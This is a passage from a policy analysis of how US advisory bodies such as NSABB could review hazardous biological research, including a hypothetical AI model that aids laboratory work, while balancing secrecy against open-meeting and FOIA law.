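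Under FACA, the body could still discuss dangerous proposals in private, because it could close a meeting about a particular proposal on the same grounds that NIH's grant panels use. But it would have to announce its meetings, keep minutes and have a balanced membership, and it would need an exemption to close a general discussion of its criteria.

The sponsoring agency would also have to publish a written explanation of why the government needed a new committee and could not get the advice from an existing one. Nobody has to explain this publicly at present. The agency would have to address NSABB, the obvious candidate, and officials could say that NSABB examines policies rather than individual grants, as its chair told members in 2022.

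The body's freedom to leave things out of its yearly report has limits too. A White House policy cannot add exemptions to FOIA, so if someone requested the underlying records, the agencies could withhold them only on grounds listed in FOIA, which has no general exemption for the safety and security of research.

As of early December, no charter, membership list or announcement that the body exists had become public. If the agencies had created it as an ordinary advisory committee, they would have had to publish a notice in the Federal Register. They may be late, or they may have set up a federal-only group without announcing it.

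Delay hurts scientists whose projects are on hold. NIH stated in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay suspended until both the new guidance and the review body were in place. The guidance was due by 17 November.

### What the earlier closed review cost in trust

The health department had already tried having federal officials review proposals for risky research in private. Following White House guidance in 2017, it adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are dangerous pathogens that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* treats the framework as still in force in 2025, before the government had settled on a replacement.

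The framework was public, and *Senate Hearing 118-376* reprints it along with one that NSABB had proposed. But outsiders had little information about how officials applied the framework. GAO found that the department told only other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects there were and what it had done to make them safer.

Without such details, outsiders cannot tell a careful approval from a careless one, and people who already distrust the department have no reason to assume that it was careful. Some members of Congress still argue that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory leak in Wuhan, so plenty of people were ready to believe that the department had been careless.

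The government's own advisers also criticized the policy, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. The department had reconvened NSABB in 2022 and held public meetings on the policy. NSABB, an open committee, thus gave outsiders a way to question the closed one. If the government had used only federal reviewers for both jobs, those complaints might have stayed in an internal memorandum.

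### The officials' case for the new system

Officials promise the new body will be different. In a U.S. Government summary of the policy, they describe the body as "public-facing" and argue that it will evaluate dangerous research impartially and help restore public trust. They also say the policy replaces several complicated and subjective rules with one clear standard. A single body for all agencies should be more independent than an agency reviewing projects it wants to fund, and publishing the members' names lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest.

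There are good reasons to keep the reviews themselves private. Applicants need to describe unpublished ideas, and reviewers need to discuss how a project could go wrong, which might help someone who wanted to cause harm. Intelligence agencies would contribute little in public. A federal-only group could also handle an urgent case without the seven-day notice period, although that delay would rarely matter in a review that can take 30 or 90 days.

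The claim that the standard is clear has met more resistance. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will add to the confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories could hold back work on infectious diseases, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. People learn what a vague standard means from the decisions made under it, so the details in the body's yearly report will matter a good deal.

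The policy does not specify how detailed that report must be. The body could publish the number of proposals it reviewed, how many it opposed, the broad type of risk in each case and whether the funding agency followed its advice, without describing any experiment. It could also publish only a single total, which would leave outsiders knowing about as much as they did under the old framework. The interagency group on AI does not have to publish even a total.

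## Combining open and closed sessions: a worked example

NIH could also keep a hazardous question with NSABB and close only the parts of the meeting that an exemption covers. The following case and its numbers are hypothetical.

A company has built but not released an AI model. In tests, trained biologists fix 60% of failed laboratory procedures with the model and 40% with tools already available. Most of the improvement comes from one type of procedure, which would be useful to someone making a dangerous virus. The health department asks NSABB whether the model's laboratory troubleshooting ability warrants new safeguards.

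The two overall rates would hardly help an attacker. The breakdown by type of procedure might, but the members need at least some of it to choose a safeguard. If the model helps about equally with every type, the only effective safeguard might be to check every user's identity, which would burden many honest biologists. If the improvement is concentrated in one type, a filter on those requests might be enough.

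Suppose first that government evaluators ran the tests and officials properly classified the breakdown.

### The notice

NIH could copy the format used by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the safety of nuclear plants. In a notice for that committee's December 2014 meeting, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) marked each agenda item as open, closed or a mixture, and put the exemption beside each part that the committee might close. NIH's notice, published at least seven days ahead, could read:

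> The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity will meet on 9 March to advise on safeguards for AI models that assist with laboratory biology. In open session, members will hear published evidence, discuss possible safeguards and take public comments. NIH will close two sessions under 5 U.S.C. 552b(c)(1) and (c)(4), because members are likely to discuss classified information and confidential commercial information about AI models.

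This summary omits the company's name and the fact that the question concerns one unreleased model, since either would reveal that a particular product had worried officials. It is still an honest summary of the agenda, unlike NIH's notice of December 2011.

A closed session after years of open ones would attract attention no matter how NIH worded the notice. If evaluators briefed the board in closed session at every meeting, readers could not tell from the notices which briefings were alarming. But NIH would need a valid exemption to close each session, so this works only if the evaluators regularly have confidential results to report.

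### The agenda and the people in the room

The table sets out the day's sessions. The last column shows what would change if the breakdown came from a university group instead of the government.

| Session | Who attends besides the members and the designated federal officer | Government tests, classified | University finding, unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence on AI and laboratory work | The public | Open | Open |
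| Possible safeguards, their costs, and public comments | The public | Open | Open |
| The company's unpublished results and planned safeguards | Company staff, government evaluators, outside scientists bound by confidentiality agreements | Closed, exemption 4 | Closed, exemption 4 |
| Breakdown of the results by type of procedure | Whoever ran the tests; for classified results, only people with clearances | Closed, exemption 1 | Open, or dropped from the agenda |
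| Debate and vote on the recommendation | The public | Open | Open |

The company's staff would present their results, answer questions and leave before the evaluators' session. An outside critic could stay for the company's part. In its *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS); ACRS Procedures for Meetings* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets people attend a session on proprietary information if they have an agreement giving them access to it. Officials check the agreement and consult the information's owner about who may observe. NIH could do the same, but a company could refuse to sign an agreement with a critic it disliked.

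Only members with clearances could hear the breakdown, so NIH would need enough cleared members for a quorum. Evaluators could write an unclassified summary for the other members, but the public could probably read it too.

If a member known to advise one AI company withdraws from the closed sessions because of a conflict of interest, anyone who reads the minutes can guess whose model the board discussed. NIH could check members for ties to all the major developers before the meeting and appoint enough members without such ties that nobody has to withdraw.

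The final debate is open, so a member might accidentally reveal something from the classified session, and the designated federal officer cannot close the meeting immediately. Before leaving the classified session, the members could agree with a classification official on a short list of statements they may repeat in public. The open debate would be a little stilted, but the audience could hear why members disagreed, which nobody outside the room could do when the board reviewed the H5N1 papers in March 2012.

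### Minutes, summary and recommendation

The full minutes would record the evaluators' findings, the members' questions and their decisions, with the test report attached. NIH would keep that version in a secure file and release a copy without the parts that FOIA exemptions 1 and 4 cover. The public version should still contain the agenda, the votes, the reason for closing each session and most of the names. If the company had not announced its model, NIH could probably withhold the names of the company's staff as confidential commercial information, at least until the model's release.

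FACA requires only a yearly report on closed sessions, but NIH could publish a summary of a page or two within days. It would give the question, the kinds of evidence the members heard, how confident they were, which safeguards they rejected and why anyone dissented. Officials might agree to declassify the rates of 60% and 40%. The summary should also list the subjects NIH invited speakers to discuss, because Osterholm complained in 2012 largely about who was absent.

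The recommendation has to make sense to companies whose staff have no clearances. The board might advise developers to verify users' identities once a model makes trained biologists 50% more successful than they are with existing tools. Anyone could discuss and criticize that threshold. Officials would learn from a classified annex which type of procedure needs a filter, and they could tell the company privately. The company might still ignore the advice and release the model.

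### The same finding from a university group

Suppose instead that the company lent the model to a university group, which found the same pattern with funding from a private foundation and wants to publish it. The danger and the members are the same, but officials cannot classify results that the government does not control, and exemption 4 is hard to apply to results that their owners plan to publish. Exemption 9(B) is not much easier to apply, because advice on safeguards for a model that nobody can yet use does not obviously involve a government action that disclosure could frustrate.

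NIH would discover this while drafting the notice, before any member had seen the finding. Even sending the group's manuscript to the members would be risky, since it would become a committee document like any other, and the group could lose control of its paper by asking the biosecurity board for advice. NIH might still cite exemptions 4 and 6, as it did for the 1918 virus research, but that would be hard to defend under the text of the law.

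The government's evaluators could repeat the university's tests and classify their own results. The board could then lawfully close the session and would have an independent check on the finding, but the tests would take weeks or months. The university group could still publish. The company could also repeat the tests and submit the results in confidence, but it has the most to lose and would control the evidence.

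Asking the board a conditional question is probably the best option under present law. NIH could ask in public what the government should do if a model raised trained biologists' success rate at a hazardous type of procedure by half, without saying which type or whether such a model exists. Federal employees could then read the breakdown in private and decide whether the condition applied. The public would see the rule and the reasons for it. However, nobody outside the government could object if officials misread the evidence, and board members could not help officials interpret it.

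### How the reactor committee does it

Since 1980 a statute has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prevent unauthorized disclosure of "safeguards information", meaning details of how nuclear sites protect their materials and vital equipment. NIH has no such statute. The information is unclassified, but the commission's statute brings it within exemption 3. The 2014 notice cited that exemption to close part of a session on a proposed rule about accidents more severe than a plant's designers had planned for, and the rest of the session was open.

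The committee uses other exemptions when they fit better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *682nd Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2020) listed a February 2021 session of nearly an hour and a half, closed under exemption 1 and described only as "Interaction with the Navy". A notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) cited exemption 4 to close part of a discussion of a construction permit for the Kemmerer reactor project.

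In some ways, the commission is also more open than FACA requires. It states in its 2025 procedures that the Act does not apply to the committee's subcommittees, because the full committee always reviews their work. The public can still observe most subcommittee meetings, with at least ten days' notice, though members may meet staff privately and without notice to discuss draft rules and other sensitive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Minutes of the 727th Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025) are dated 19 September, well within the 90-day limit for a meeting that ended on 10 July.

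This system would suit the hypothetical AI model fairly well. The committee can name its subject in public and withhold only the details, because everybody knows that nuclear plants have guards. Naming "AI models that assist with laboratory biology" would be equally harmless. The system would suit the two-page summary much less well, because disclosing even the subject would be hazardous. A statute could justify closing the session, but NIH would still have to describe it in a public notice.

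The committee also depends on political support. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* reports that a May 2025 executive order is reducing the committee's work to the minimum the law requires and limiting its reviews to truly novel issues.

### How the Defense Science Board does it

The Defense Science Board advises the Pentagon on science and technology, and much of its work is classified. The Department of Defense wrote in *Defense Science Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2018) that the meeting's purpose was to "obtain, review, and evaluate classified information". The Department of Defense (2024) later used the same phrase.

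The 2018 notice still listed about a dozen subjects, including the power grid, undersea issues and the "threats and promise of biotechnology". It appeared in the Federal Register on 2 July, after the meeting's scheduled start on 27 June. In another notice, the Department of Defense announced that members would vote on the classified findings of a task force on emerging biotechnologies and national security. So a FACA committee can examine hazardous biology and vote on its conclusions while disclosing only the general subject.

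It can close whole meetings because classified material comes up throughout. For one such meeting, the Department of Defense reported that an under secretary had made the decision in writing after consulting the department's lawyers. The department has since begun using a Science, Technology and Innovation Board, whose relationship to the older board is unclear. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) closed all three days of the new board's July meeting.

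NSABB could use this approach for the classified tests but not for the university's finding. Even for the tests, NSABB would lose too much cooperation. The Pentagon can act on secret advice by changing its own plans, but NSABB depends on companies and universities to follow its advice. They have little reason to accept costly safeguards if they cannot see the basis for them.

### Managed access to the details

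Scientists can also restrict the details themselves. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. They found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed the corresponding DNA. The team privately alerted suppliers and software makers and helped them improve the software before publishing. The improved versions caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

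The article is public, but the sensitive data and computer code are not. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds them in tiers according to how hazardous they are. Researchers who want access must explain who they are and why they need it, and sign an agreement before receiving anything. There are also arrangements for releasing the material once the risk has fallen.

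The government never managed to build such a system for the H5N1 papers. Wittmann's team had one ready by the time they published, and chose a non-governmental body to run it. Readers of the article can learn that a weakness existed, how well the repair worked, and that some sequences still get through, without receiving the sequences.

The hypothetical university group could publish its overall rates and leave the breakdown with a similar organization. That would protect the public without any new law, but would not help NSABB much. If NIH obtained the breakdown for the members, the breakdown would become a committee document regardless of any agreement NIH had signed, and the members would still have no exemption under which to discuss it. Each member could apply for access as a private scientist, but if they all did so at NIH's suggestion, a court could reasonably ask whether the material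 had been made available to the committee.

### A narrow secrecy law for biology

Congress could fill this gap by protecting a defined class of hazardous biological information, as it has with information about nuclear plants. Exemption 3 would then allow NIH to close the university session, and the matching FOIA exemption would cover the manuscript.

The nuclear statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, has useful limits. The commission may apply only "the minimum restrictions needed" and must find that disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. When it makes a rule, it must invite public comment and tell Congress what it intends to protect and why. Courts can review whether particular information falls under the law. The commission cannot use the law to withhold information from the responsible congressional committees or to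 hide the routes and quantities of certain nuclear shipments.

A biological version could cover specific details that would significantly increase someone's ability to make, obtain or spread a dangerous pathogen. The breakdown in the hypothetical case would qualify. Congress should expressly exclude from it information about laboratory accidents, the number of projects under review, votes and the names of advisers, because agencies have the strongest motive to hide those.

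The definition would be much harder to write than the nuclear one because details of how a virus behaves may be valuable to a vaccine maker, while a plant's security plan concerns one site and is of little use to scientists elsewhere. The nuclear law also allows civil penalties for anyone who breaks the commission's rules, whether or not they hold a licence. If Congress copied that provision, the government could fine a university biologist for publishing their own results, which would raise serious free-speech problems. NSABB needs only a law that limits what the government and its advisers must release.

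Critics of such laws argue that secrecy powers grow and that officials use them to conceal mistakes. The nuclear statute offers some support for this argument. The commission originally had to report to Congress every quarter on how it used the power. That duty ended in May 2000, but the commission kept the power. A neighbouring section lets the energy secretary restrict some information about atomic weapons even after the government has declassified it.

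Congress could make a biological secrecy law expire every five years, and sooner if the health department stopped reporting on its use. It could also require officials to compare the harm from disclosure with what someone could already learn from published sources. The two-page summary might qualify for secrecy under that test because of the connection it draws, but an embarrassing memorandum about lax oversight would not. Officials would still apply the test first, and a requester might wait years for a court to correct them. The gap in the present law justifies a statute this narrow, though a looser one would probably do more harm than the gap does.

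### Delayed release of minutes

Some information is hazardous only for a while. The company in the hypothetical case will eventually release its model or abandon it, and a developer can often fix a weak safeguard. FOIA is poorly suited to this because an agency has to decide whether a record is exempt when someone requests it, and doesn't have to review the record again unless it receives another request.

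Congress could let agencies withhold the minutes of certain closed sessions for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and then require them to publish the minutes. NIH would release the agenda, attendance and votes immediately, except for any name that would identify the product, and would publish the rest when the period ended, without waiting for a request. Scientists could then compare the members' predictions with what the model had done, and members who knew this would happen might be more careful about their claims.

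A delay does not solve the problem of a method that will still be dangerous in twenty years. It also encourages extensions, which an official who made a bad decision would have good reason to want. Someone outside NIH should therefore have to approve any extension, and the public should be able to see how many have been granted. A delay could also do harm by holding back warnings that the public needed at once. If the board advised that a model was too dangerous to release and the government ignored the advice, two years would be far too long for the public to wait to find out.

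### An independent check on closures

At present, a lawsuit is the only outside check on an agency's decision to close a session, and there is rarely time to win one before the session takes place.

Congress could require advisory committees to record their closed sessions, as agencies covered by the Sunshine Act usually must. In *Common Cause*, the courts could order the release of transcripts of two budget meetings only because the transcripts existed. A recording of NSABB's March 2012 meeting would have settled much of the argument between Osterholm and Patterson, at least for someone with a clearance. Recordings of hazardous discussions need secure storage, but NIH already has to keep detailed minutes of them.

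Someone outside NIH, such as the health department's inspector general, could then listen to the recordings and check whether the discussion fit the stated exemption. If members had spent an hour of a classified session criticizing NIH's grant policy, the inspector general could order that hour released. The review could happen after the meeting, so it would not delay urgent advice. Each year the inspector general would publish the number of closed sessions and how many went beyond their legal grounds for closure.

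This reform answers the objection about secrecy most directly, because it adds no power to withhold anything. The inspector could tell whether a discussion matched its exemption, but might not notice that a scientific argument was wrong or that NIH had failed to invite an important witness. An inspector who works for the same secretary as NIH may also be lenient. A reviewer at another agency would be more independent but would probably know less biology.

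### The research review board proposed in Congress

The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), sponsored by Rand Paul. It would bar agencies from funding high-risk research on dangerous pathogens without the approval of a new Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would have nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. All nine would receive security clearances, so the board would avoid NSABB's quorum problem.

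The bill has had bipartisan support. The Senate's homeland security committee approved an earlier version by 8 votes to 1 in September 2024, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. *Business Meeting on July 30, 2025*, by the committee's chief clerk, Kilbride (2025), records a vote of 11 to 2 for the current version. The committee sent it to the full Senate in September 2025. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* page showed no further action, and the site's entry for the House companion had not changed since that bill's introduction in March 2025. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes one of them.

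FACA would not govern the board, because the board's decisions would bind agencies. The Sunshine Act probably would not either, because it applies to an agency headed by a group only if the President appoints a majority of the group with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), as Paul introduced it, all nine members needed that consent. The 2025 text expressly requires it only for the executive director. A passage about clearances still refers to nominees "being considered for confirmation", so a court might conclude that Congress meant the others to need consent too, but the plain wording suggests they do not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) does not mention either openness law.

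The board could therefore hold all its meetings in private. FOIA would still apply to its records, and FACA would probably apply to any advisory panel of outside experts it set up. Two congressional committees could see everything the board received or wrote, and GAO would audit it.

The board would also have to publish a yearly report with its findings, its decisions, the names of the institutions involved and the views of any member who wanted to include them. The July 2026 policy requires much less of its own review body. But the first report is due 360 days after the board sets up a panel of outside experts, and the bill only says that the board "may" set one up. Read literally, the bill would never require a report from a board that didn't appoint a panel. The public version may leave out only a classified annex, so the bill provides no obvious way to withhold a finding that is unclassified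 but dangerous.

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Gerald Parker, NSABB's chair in 2022, proposes an independent agency that would regulate risky research regardless of who funded it. The Senate bill covers only federally funded research, so its board's decision would not affect the company's model in the hypothetical case. The proposed agency would also publish its reasons for individual decisions as far as privacy, business secrets and security allowed, and external experts would sit on the board that heard appeals.

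An agency that can veto research has more reason to hide its mistakes than one that only gives advice, since a bad veto could delay a vaccine and a bad approval could let a dangerous experiment go ahead. Congress could reduce the risk of concealment with one sentence placing the board under the Sunshine Act. Most of the board's work would concern unpublished proposals, which the Act's exemption 4 often covers, as it does for NIH's grant panels. The board would therefore keep most of the privacy it needs, but its members would have to vote on the record each time they wanted to close a meeting.
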